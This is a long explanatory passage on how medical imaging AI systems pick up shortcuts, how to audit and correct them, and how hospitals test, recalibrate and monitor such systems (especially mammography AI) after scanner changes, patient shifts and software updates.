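Some shortcuts come from the disease itself. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that the molecular features that AI systems predict from slides depend strongly on one another and on features such as tumour grade. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), so a system can predict the mutation by recognizing MSI.

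In a hypothetical group of 1,000 bowel cancers, 150 have MSI. Sixty of those have a BRAF mutation, as do 34 of the other 850. A system that recognized only MSI would find 60 of the 94 mutations, with a specificity of 90%. But it would miss all 34 mutations in tumours without MSI, and it could not distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours among those with MSI. A doctor who already knows the MSI result needs a BRAF test that can distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours within each group.

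The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, bowel, lung and womb cancer. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who shared a feature, such as MSI. For some predictions, the AI was right in just over 80% of cases, compared with about 75% using only tumour grade, which pathologists already record. A review described earlier rates BRAF prediction as good enough for clinical use, but these results are a reason to ask first how well it works among patients with the same MSI status.

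This kind of shortcut is less arbitrary than a letter in the corner of an image, since a link between two features of a tumour may hold in many hospitals. A tool that relies on it could still be useful for choosing whom to test, but the University of Warwick's release, *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, advises against treating such tools as replacements for molecular testing.

### Auditing a system for shortcuts

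An audit starts with a list of everything else that might differ between patients with and without the disease. The list should include the hospital, the scanner, the stain, the year, marks made by staff, tubes and other treatment, the patient's age and sex, and related molecular features. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for testing AI on prostate biopsies, the researchers say they selected patients differently for different groups, so the mix of cancer grades varied with the scanner.

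The auditor calculates how well each item on the list would predict the diagnosis by itself. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, the share of patients with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% between groups. If two equally large groups had those rates, a system that recognized only the group would reach an AUC of 0.71 for MSI. It counts against the system if a by-product alone comes close to the system's AUC, or if the developers don't know where their images came from. Neither finding yet shows that the system uses the by-product.

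Next, the auditor scores the system separately within each hospital and on each type of scanner. A pooled AUC of 0.90 with about 0.88 in every hospital is reassuring. If the AUC within each hospital is only about 0.65, most of the apparent skill came from recognizing the hospital. This check can't detect a shortcut that exists within every hospital, such as a drain, so the auditor also has to test the system on ill and healthy patients without drains. Small groups give very uncertain results, and an auditor who checks enough of them will find a poor score by chance.

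Developers then need to test the system at hospitals whose images were not used to train it. A large drop in accuracy counts against the system but may have other causes. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes mutation classifiers that did worse on patients from another hospital, and lists differences in staining, scanners, tissue handling and patients as possible causes. It also mentions a study in which the AI agreed less with one test for MSI, possibly because two laboratory tests disagreed with each other. An auditor should therefore check that the new hospital defines the disease the same way. A good result is not conclusive either, because the same shortcut may work at the new hospital.

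An auditor who knows where the tumour is can cover it in the image. If the system still reports a tumour at nearly the same rate, it must be using something else. The auditor can also cover the background and leave the tumour visible, and a collapse in accuracy would then be evidence that the system relies on the background. However, a covered image is unlike any the system has processed before, and the outline of the cover may reveal the tumour's size and shape, so it is better to cover an area of the same size in healthy patients' images too. A disease can also have real effects outside the tumour, so a system that uses the surrounding area may still be responding to the disease. For patterns that people can't see, such as those in REDMOD's scans of the pancreas, nobody knows exactly what to cover.

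The auditor can then test whether the system's features reveal a by-product, such as the hospital, by freezing the system and training a small new classifier to predict the by-product from those features. If the classifier succeeds, that is only a warning, because the kidney network could recognize the stain but apparently didn't use it for the disease. Failure is more informative, provided that she trained a new classifier. Daouk and colleagues report that their network recognized the stain no better than chance when μ₂ was zero, but at that setting the part of the network that predicts the stain was untrained, so the features could still have contained the information.

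The most direct evidence comes from changing the by-product while keeping the disease the same. A dermatologist can photograph a mole before and after marking it with ink, and a laboratory can scan one slide on two scanners. An auditor can also digitally erase a letter from an X-ray, if the edit leaves no trace of its own. None of these changes should affect the score. The auditor should count how many patients' scores cross the cut-off after the change, and compare that with how many cross it in a repeat photograph or scan with nothing changed. If adding ink moves 20% of harmless moles above the cut-off and a repeat photograph moves 1%, the system depends on the ink, even if its AUC is high.

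The audit can only cover by-products that someone thought of. Testing the AI on hospitals excluded entirely from training is the best protection against the others, since it can reveal a problem even when no one knows the cause. This works better with many hospitals that differ in equipment and patients than with one that resembles the training hospitals.

### Sex, race and age as shortcuts

Neural networks can recognize a patient's sex or race from images in which doctors cannot. If the disease is more common in one group in the training data, the network can use that trait as a shortcut to the diagnosis. It will then tend to miss the disease in the group where it was rarer.

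Müller and Berens produced this effect on purpose. From a public collection of chest X-rays, they selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or a woman without it. They tested the network on images with the opposite pattern, in which most patients with an effusion were women. Its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Women with an effusion would have got low scores because their X-rays looked like women's, and many would have fallen below the cut-off.

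Average figures can hide such misses. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have a disease, and a system finds 720 of the men and 130 of the women. Its overall sensitivity is 85%, but it misses 10% of the men and 35% of the women. A hospital should ask for the sensitivity for each group at the operating point the hospital uses. The AUC for each group isn't enough, because a system can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group lower scores.

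The problem also occurs with data that nobody deliberately skewed. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray networks wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were women or Black. SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* describes a newer study from Harvard Medical School, which tested four pathology models on slides of 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had difficulty distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients.

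Senior author Kun-Hsing Yu attributes such errors to models that extract demographic information from the tissue and then rely on patterns linked to it. That may be right for some tasks, but a gap in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. A group may have had fewer training images, or its tumours may be harder to classify. Achara and colleagues cite work in which models encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. The remedy depends on the cause. If a group had too few training images, the model needs more of them, and removing information about race from the features would not help much.

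Age and sex can also be legitimate evidence. Hetairos takes the patient's age as an input because some brain tumours occur mainly in children, and a pathologist would use it too. This link comes from the disease rather than a by-product, so it should hold in other hospitals.

### Heat maps and what they leave open

Developers often answer worries about shortcuts with a heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the system's output. A heat map that highlights the tumour does not prove that the system recognized the tumour.

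There are several ways to make one. A saliency map uses calculus to find how much the score s would change with a tiny change in each pixel x_i:

importance of pixel i = |∂s/∂x_i|

Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, where each unit responds to some pattern at particular places in the image. It weights each unit's responses by how strongly the unit affects the score, adds them up and stretches the result over the image, which is why its maps are blurry. An occlusion map shows how far the score drops when each patch of the image is covered in turn.

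These methods can produce very different maps for the same image, and some hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers that networks had learned in training with random ones. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced much the same maps, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. Grad-CAM's maps did change. If a method passes this test, its maps depend on the network's training, but they may still misrepresent the reasons for the network's answer.

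An occlusion map measures real changes in the score, but it can still miss a cue the network relies on. Suppose an X-ray has two hospital markers, and the network gives a score of 0.9 if it finds either one. Covering either marker alone leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still visible. The map therefore shows neither marker as important, although the score depends entirely on them. The example is realistic because the COVID-19 models had several interchangeable cues.

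A map can also highlight areas outside the disease when the system does use the disease to make its prediction. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer on breast ultrasound images. It predicted the diagnosis reliably, but the patches that their map rated highest could lie outside the lesion. They interpret this as the model failing to base its diagnosis on the lesion. But their map measures how similar each patch's features are to a summary of the whole image, and a transformer mixes information between patches before it makes that summary, so a background patch can end up with information about the lesion. The researchers could have tested their interpretation more directly by covering the lesion and checking whether the prediction changed.

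Even a faithful heat map shows which part of the image the system used, but not which feature of that part. If a system predicts BRAF mutations by recognizing MSI or a high tumour grade, its heat map will correctly highlight the tumour, and a pathologist will find it convincing. Likewise, a bright area over the lung could reflect a tumour, scanner noise or the patient's build.

Heat maps become more useful when researchers compare them across a whole dataset. Achara and colleagues divide each image into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each of three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as sex. The audited model may be using sex if its ranking is more similar to the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking is. In their experiments, this extra similarity grew as they strengthened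 the link between sex and disease in the training data. Researchers don't need to see the cue to use this method, but they do need to suspect the right trait and train two extra models, and the result is still a correlation.

### Synthetic and altered images

Another approach is to make a picture of what the network associates with a diagnosis. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) started with random images and adjusted the pixels 8,192 times to raise the network's score for one type of tissue, without changing the network. Four pathologists then tried to name the tissue in these synthetic images and in real images from bowel cancer slides. The pathologists' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for the synthetic ones, where 0 means agreement no better than chance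 and 1 means perfect agreement.

Gustav and colleagues also made "activation atlases", in which each picture reproduces the average of a group of similar responses inside the network. Agreement between pathologists was 0.82 when these pictures showed broad groups of cancer, but only 0.11 for closely related subtypes. The method therefore helped least with the fine distinctions where an AI might outperform a pathologist. Gustav and colleagues caution that the images don't faithfully reconstruct how the network decides, and that agreement between pathologists doesn't validate the network. A synthetic image full of scanner noise would be a useful warning, but a network could produce a tumour-like image and still rely on scanner noise.

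To make a counterfactual image, a generator changes a real patient's image step by step, keeping it realistic, until the classifier's result changes. Lang and colleagues used such images to study race and eyeliner. They are stronger evidence than a heat map because the classifier has responded to the altered image. But a generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so it may change several linked features at once. If women with thick eyeliner in the training photographs also tended to be younger, the generator might make the skin look younger as it thickens the eyeliner. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to photograph the same people with and without eyeliner.

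An explanation is therefore most useful to an auditor deciding whether to use a system when it looks wrong. If a map highlights a letter in the corner of the image, she knows what to erase, but she still has to do the other checks if it highlights the tumour.

### Removing a shortcut during training

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train the system not to use it. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this on their chest X-rays and on retinal scans. For the retinal scans, the system had to find drusen (deposits under the retina), and the researchers added an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. In both cases, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images.

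The simplest remedy is rebalancing. The developers show the network the rare combinations more often, such as women with an effusion, until sex no longer predicts the disease. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict sex from the features, and trains the main network to make it fail. Other methods divide the features into one part for the disease (z₁) and one for the shortcut (z₂), and penalize any statistical dependence D between them:

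total error = error on both tasks + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The methods differ in how they measure D, for example by distance correlation or mutual information.

| Training method | Chest X-rays, original test images (AUC) | Chest X-rays, reversed link (AUC) | Retinal scans, reversed link (AUC) | Sex guessed from the disease features | Training time, chest X-rays |
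|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

Most of the improvement on the chest X-rays came from rebalancing. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC on the reversed images by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs, but it brought the accuracy of predicting the patient's sex from the disease features close to the 50% expected by chance. On the retinal scans, combining the two methods worked clearly better than rebalancing alone.

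None of the methods in the table lowered the AUC on the original test images, but another method, not in the table and based on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, lowered it from 0.79 to 0.74. The original images did not have the 95% link between sex and disease. On test images that did, removing the shortcut might well have lowered the AUC, because the network without a remedy would have benefited from using it. A hospital that compares two systems on images with the same bias as the training data can therefore choose the worse one.

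In the kidney study, strongly penalizing the network for recognizing the stain raised the uncertainty of its predictions about the disease from about 0.06 to 0.5 and did not improve their accuracy. A gentler method, which pushed the network's guesses about the stain towards an even split, changed neither uncertainty nor accuracy. There was no measurable shortcut to begin with, so neither method could be expected to help.

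Müller and Berens tested strong links between the shortcut and the diagnosis, and most of the methods helped less when the link was weaker. On the retinal scans, the methods made little difference until the shortcut matched the diagnosis in about 90% of cases. Müller and Berens also removed one shortcut that they already knew about and had labels for. A developer who doesn't know that drains are a problem can't rebalance for them. A network that loses one shortcut may also start using another, as the COVID-19 models did, so the audit has to be repeated on the retrained system.

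Developers can avoid some of this by choosing the training data more carefully. According to Müller and Berens, earlier work on the COVID-19 images found that doing so can improve results in other hospitals even when it leaves fewer images to train on. In the example of the two hospitals, the developers could keep all 40 ill patients from hospital B but only 60 of its healthy ones, so that both hospitals had a disease rate of 40%. The letter in the corner would then no longer predict the disease, but the developers would lose 900 images and would have to recalibrate the scores before using the system at hospital B.

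## Testing and monitoring the system in the hospital that will use it

A system that responds to real signs of disease can still perform badly in a new hospital, because its scores also depend on how the hospital makes its images. Sharper X-rays or darker tissue stains may raise the scores of both ill and healthy patients, and a cut-off chosen at another hospital will then flag too many people. Researchers use "distribution shift" to mean any difference between the cases used to build or test a system and those it now receives.

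The patients may differ too. Suppose a system's probabilities are well calibrated in a referral hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and a screening service where 1% have it starts using the system. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correction is simple (the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p)):

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new hospital / odds of disease in the old one)

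A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 in the referral hospital. In the screening service, the odds are 4 × (0.0101 / 0.25) = 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%. A doctor there who read the score as the probability of cancer would think cancer almost six times as likely as it was.

Hospitals have different rules for handling a flag. In the archive study by Kelly and colleagues, one service sent every recall to an arbitration panel, which reviewed 12.1% of women. Another sent only disagreements, and its panel reviewed 2.7%. A number of extra flags that is only a nuisance at one service could be unmanageable at the other.

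### The NHS live deployment

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Google's mammography system ran on new cases at 12 sites of two NHS screening services in London. Kelly and colleagues analysed 9,266 scans. The readers did not see the system's output, and it did not affect any woman's care.

The researchers had chosen a cut-off for each service from archive images, mostly taken in 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the share of women the AI flagged with the share the first human reader wanted to recall. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they used recall rates as a stand-in for accuracy. Their target was for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and for the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual level. The AI's recall rate was far above the target at both services, so they used the new scans to choose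 stricter cut-offs.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original cut-off | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new cut-off | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Remaining difference | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |

The new cut-off only just met the recall target at Service 1 and did not fully solve the problem at Service 2, where the AI still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. Xi and Golden say the deployment successfully identified the shift, which is fair, since it did so without recalling anyone needlessly.

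Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to a change of X-ray machine. In the archive, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. They call this a doubling, but the increase is closer to 70%. The explanation is plausible because the newer machine's rate is close to the initial rates in the live deployment. However, the two machines had scanned different women, and other things had changed since 2016. The human readers had become more specific, especially at Service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of women also varied a lot from week to week. The deployment can't show how much each factor contributed.

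### What a change of equipment can do

An earlier Scottish study gives stronger evidence that equipment alone can cause such a jump. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia on 55,916 past examinations from NHS Grampian, the health board that covers Aberdeen. At the developer's preset cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, even though its AUC was 0.95.

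Mia's developer used some of the local cases to choose a stricter cut-off, but Mia's recall rate still jumped partway through the study. The jumps came on different dates for different machines and coincided with upgrades to the machines' own software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. A change in the patients is an unlikely explanation, because the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed and the jumps followed each machine's upgrade date. Using separate cut-offs for the two software versions lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

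A cut-off can also flag too few women, which is more dangerous because it creates no extra work, so staff may not notice. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial system in a Swiss screening programme. With one cut-off for all machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines.

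Lowering the cut-off for the Philips machines reduced the misses from 12 to eight, which was still poor. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines, even if it is licensed for them, as this one was. They tested the cut-offs on the same images they had used to choose them, so the results on new patients might be worse.

### The steps before full use

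A hospital should first test the system on its own past cases, whose outcomes it already knows. Such a test can quickly include many cancer cases (the Scottish study had 450) and show whether the system ranks local patients well. The cases should be recent and cover every machine and software version in use. The test can't show whether today's images still resemble the past ones, or whether the system will reliably receive new images and return its results.

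The next step is a silent run, in which the system analyses new patients' images but clinicians don't see the output. *The silent trial* (2022) reports that an AI system for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent run. This meant it ranked patients no better than chance, so changing the cut-off could not have fixed it. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

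The London run also showed that the AI's result was typically ready about 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took about two days. But a silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to the output or whether patients will benefit. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for randomized trials, which can measure patients' outcomes.

A silent run also delays some diagnoses, because some women whom only the AI flags will have cancer and nobody acts on the flag. If Google's system found extra cancers as often as Mia did in GEMINI (11 among 10,889 women), about nine women in the London run would have had a diagnosis delayed. This is a reason to keep the silent run no longer than necessary, but not to skip it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that researchers who reviewed silent trials want them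 to become mandatory.

The hospital can then choose the cut-off score above which the system flags a scan. If it can review flags on 7% of women, it finds the score that 7% of recent scans exceed, separately for each type of machine. This doesn't require any cancer diagnoses. The hospital then has to check how many known cancers in the past cases would fall below that cut-off, and decide whether the extra cancers found justify the false alarms. It also has to check a cut-off chosen on one month's scans against the next month's, as the result at Service 2 shows.

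Finally, the hospital can start using the AI's output at one site, with its existing safeguards in place. For example, the AI could prompt extra reviews but not cancel recalls, as in GEMINI. A limited start can show how much work the flags create and how often staff dismiss them, but it will include too few cancers to detect a small change in how many the hospital misses.

### What shows within a week and what takes years

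The number of cancers needed to measure sensitivity follows from a standard formula, where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.0025 = 246 cancers. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the hospital needs about 31,000 screens. The London run found 73 cancers, so an estimate of 80% would have had a margin of about nine points either way.

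A single screening service finds cancers slowly. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports that South Birmingham's screening service ran Mia silently for eight months, during which human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. At that pace, finding 246 would take just over two years. Even then, the hospital would know only how many of the cancers its readers found were also flagged by the AI. To count the cancers everyone missed, it has to wait up to three years for interval cancers to appear.

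A change in the recall rate can be detected much sooner. If the AI normally flags 5% of women, it will flag about 15 in 300 scans. If that rate doubled, it would flag about 30, whereas chance alone would produce more than 26 flags well under 1% of the time. Even the smaller London service scanned 300 women in about a week.

| What to watch | When a problem can show | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
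| Rejected images, and machine and software versions | The same day | New equipment or a technical failure |
| Share of women flagged, by machine, for the AI and the first reader | Days or weeks | A shift in the images or patients |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | Months | Too many false alarms |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at screening | About two years | A large loss of accuracy |
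| Interval cancers | More than three years | Cancers that both the AI and the readers missed |

The first reader's recall rate helps to explain a change in the AI's. If both rise, the likely cause is a change in the patients, perhaps because more women are attending for the first time. If only the AI's rate rises, as in Scotland, staff should check the equipment first. A stable recall rate doesn't prove that the system is safe, because it could flag the usual number of women but the wrong ones. Staff would need data from about 137 cancers, or 17,000 screens, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

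It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire AI systems in routine use.

### Recalibration after a shift

When scores drift, a hospital can move the cut-off or convert the scores back to their old scale. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to convert the scores without knowing who has cancer. The team included staff from Mia's developer and Éva Ambrózay, the Hungarian radiologist.

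One way to adjust an AI's scores for a new scanner is to match them by rank. If 6% of women scored above 0.30 on the old scanner and 6% score above 0.45 on the new one, a new score of 0.45 becomes 0.30. Once every score is converted this way, the old cut-off works again. On images from a make of scanner absent from the training data, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) from 0.30 to 0.65. On two other makes, the index barely changed, but the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. It also restored that balance for tissue images from two hospitals with different staining. For mammography, about 250 cases from the new scanner were enough to make the adjustment.

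Rank matching works only if the new patients are about as ill as the old ones. If a clinic starts to see more women with cancer, the method will treat their high scores as an effect of the scanner and wrongly lower them. A hospital that uses rank matching should record the size of each correction and investigate large ones. The method also doesn't change how the AI ranks patients scanned on the same machine, so it can't help when that ranking is poor.

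### Rejecting unsuitable images and uncertain results

Some images should never get a score from the AI. Google's system automatically excluded women with breast implants, scans with missing or extra views, and images below a minimum size. Xi and Golden report that about 8.7% of cases in their companion study needed two human readers for such reasons, so a hospital still needs some second readers.

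The hospital should also compare the machine and software version recorded in each image file with a list of the versions it has tested. The Scottish researchers used this information to trace the jump in recalls to the software upgrade, and an automatic check could have caught the upgrade on the first day. Staff can't rely on their own impression of image quality. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which Verboom and colleagues added noise, blur and contrast problems to 80 mammograms. The changes affected two commercial AI systems more than they affected 13 radiologists.

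A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, returning no diagnosis and referring the case to a person. If Hetairos abstained below a confidence of 0.5, it would refer 30% of the slides in its internal validation set and 45% of those from outside collections. A rise in the share of cases referred is therefore also an early sign of a shift, and a hospital can measure it without knowing the correct diagnoses.

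### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones and limits how often the set omits the correct one. The hospital needs some calibration cases with confirmed diagnoses that the developers did not use for training. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500, but 19 brain-tumour slides are enough to show the method:

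1. For each calibration slide, calculate 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the n results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 19 slides and an error rate of 10%, this is position 18.
3. For a new slide, include every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 minus that result.

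If the 18th result is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

| New slide | Medulloblastoma | Ependymoma | Meningioma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | Medulloblastoma |
| B | 48% | 41% | 11% | Medulloblastoma or ependymoma |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The software can report the single diagnosis for slide A and refer B and C to a pathologist. Over many slides, the sets should include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

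Even if 90% of a system's answers are guaranteed to include the correct diagnosis, its single diagnoses may be right less than 90% of the time. Among 1,000 slides, 600 might get a single diagnosis and 400 a longer list. The guarantee allows 100 errors, and if they were all among the 600, one in six single diagnoses would be wrong. A hospital that plans to act on single diagnoses should measure their accuracy separately.

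The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new ones behave like random draws from the same pool. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this condition. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* used molecular data to classify pancreatic tumours, aiming for sets that would include the correct subtype 95% of the time. In a new group of patients, the best of four versions of the method reached only about 85%, even though some versions included a correction for the shift. The guarantee therefore tends to fail when conditions change, which is when a hospital would most like to rely on it.

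The guarantee can also fail when the calibration cases are related. Thousands of cells from 20 slides provide much less independent evidence than the same number of cells from separate slides, because cells on the same slide were prepared together. *PathoSafe* reports that a guarantee based on individual cells held in only 20% of repeated tests on a public microscopy dataset.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* explains that a large prediction set mainly shows that a case resembles several known diagnoses. It is a less reliable sign that the system lacks relevant knowledge. Because the correct diagnosis also still has to be on the system's list, conformal prediction can't replace the checks for unsuitable images.

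Even when the conformal guarantee holds, it is an average over all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The sets of possible diagnoses could include the correct one for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the Black patients, and the average would still be above 90%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that in real forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, the guarantee held on average but failed for high-risk patients. Calibrating for each subgroup helped, except in some of the rarest groups, including those with fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) points out that such remedies often produce much larger sets, which are less useful to a doctor.

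### Subgroups with very few cancers

The same shortage of cases limits tests of sensitivity by subgroup. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density in their archive of 115,973 women. But only 1,132 of the women were of mixed ethnicity, and 21 of those had cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's, but the uncertainty ranged from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The AI therefore failed the preset test for being no worse than the reader, despite its better measured result.

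Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations looks too low, because their own archive has about 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate finding 150 to 200 cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the women screened, the test would require screening at least 400,000 women in total. Only a national programme, or many hospitals that pool their results, could do that in a reasonable time.

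A single hospital can still compare how often the AI flags women in each group, because it doesn't have to wait for cancers to be diagnosed. With 1,000 women in a group, it can measure a flag rate of 6% to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the AI flagged a group much more often than the first reader did, that would suggest unnecessary recalls, and if it flagged the group much less often, the hospital would have reason to look for missed cancers. Neither result would prove that the AI is unfair, because groups differ in age, disease frequency and previous screening.

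These comparisons also depend on complete records. Kelly and colleagues report that NHS sites recorded ethnicity inconsistently. Their study also left out women who had neither a later negative screen nor a cancer diagnosis, which may have excluded some who found it hard to attend regularly. A hospital should also compare results by site and machine, because in the Swiss programme a woman's chance of having her cancer flagged depended on which machine her local site used.

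### When the vendor updates the software

An update can improve a system's average performance but worsen it for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of a commercial system, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share of all examinations given that score rose only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

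The update changed which interval cancers received the highest score, but barely changed how many did. The old version gave that score to 90 of the 200 and the new version to 89, with 23 cancers raised to the highest score and 24 lowered from it. In 20 of those 24 cases, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, so the old version's score could have been the only warning.

Before a hospital accepts an update, it should run both versions on the same past cases, including recent images from each machine and as many interval cancers as possible. A radiologist should then review the cancers that only one version flags, because the two versions can have similar totals but flag different cancers. The hospital also has to choose the cut-off again, since the same score may mean something different in the new version. A short silent run of the new version, while the old one remains in use,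 can show how many women it would flag now. The hospital should record which version produced each result and be able to return to the old one.

A fixed collection of test cases makes it easier to compare successive versions of the system. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that did this with cases from an NHS quality-assurance scheme for human readers. Such collections contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so a hospital can't use them to predict how many women a new version will flag in a clinic. They also become outdated when the hospital replaces its machines, so it has to keep adding recent cases.

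## Judging whether a real finding matters to the patient

An AI system can detect real disease, remain accurate in a new hospital and still not help patients. This happens if the cancers it finds would never have caused symptoms, or if it distinguishes two tumour types that doctors treat the same way.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

*The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* gives the classic example of overdiagnosis, a frail 90-year-old man with several other illnesses who learns that he has prostate cancer. The cancer is real, but he will probably die of something else before it troubles him. Other tumours grow so slowly that they would not harm even a much younger patient.

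Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm, in which further tests show that the patient doesn't have the disease. When a patient is overdiagnosed, a biopsy confirms the cancer, and she may then have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that cannot help her.

Doctors can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly all of them and never learn what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can only estimate the share of patients overdiagnosed, by comparing screened and unscreened groups. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group should eventually have as many diagnosed cancers as the screened group, so a lasting excess in the screened group suggests overdiagnosis. The estimate depends on how long the researchers wait and how they allow for differences between people who attend screening and people who don't.

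Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from about 10% of cancers to more than 50%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* reports a newer American estimate of about one in seven cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* gives 9.5% for a programme that screens every three years, or 3.7% after adjusting for who chose to attend. Even so, the 2025 review credits breast screening with reducing deaths from breast cancer by 20 to 30%.

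Overdiagnosis can be more common in other cancers. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* reports that after a cheap, sensitive test for thyroid cancer became popular in South Korea, diagnoses rose about tenfold in a decade, but deaths hardly changed. For CT screening for lung cancer, The Hospitalist (2022) cites an overdiagnosis estimate of 67.2% from a Danish trial, while *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, which covers managing lung nodules, cites 18% to 25%.

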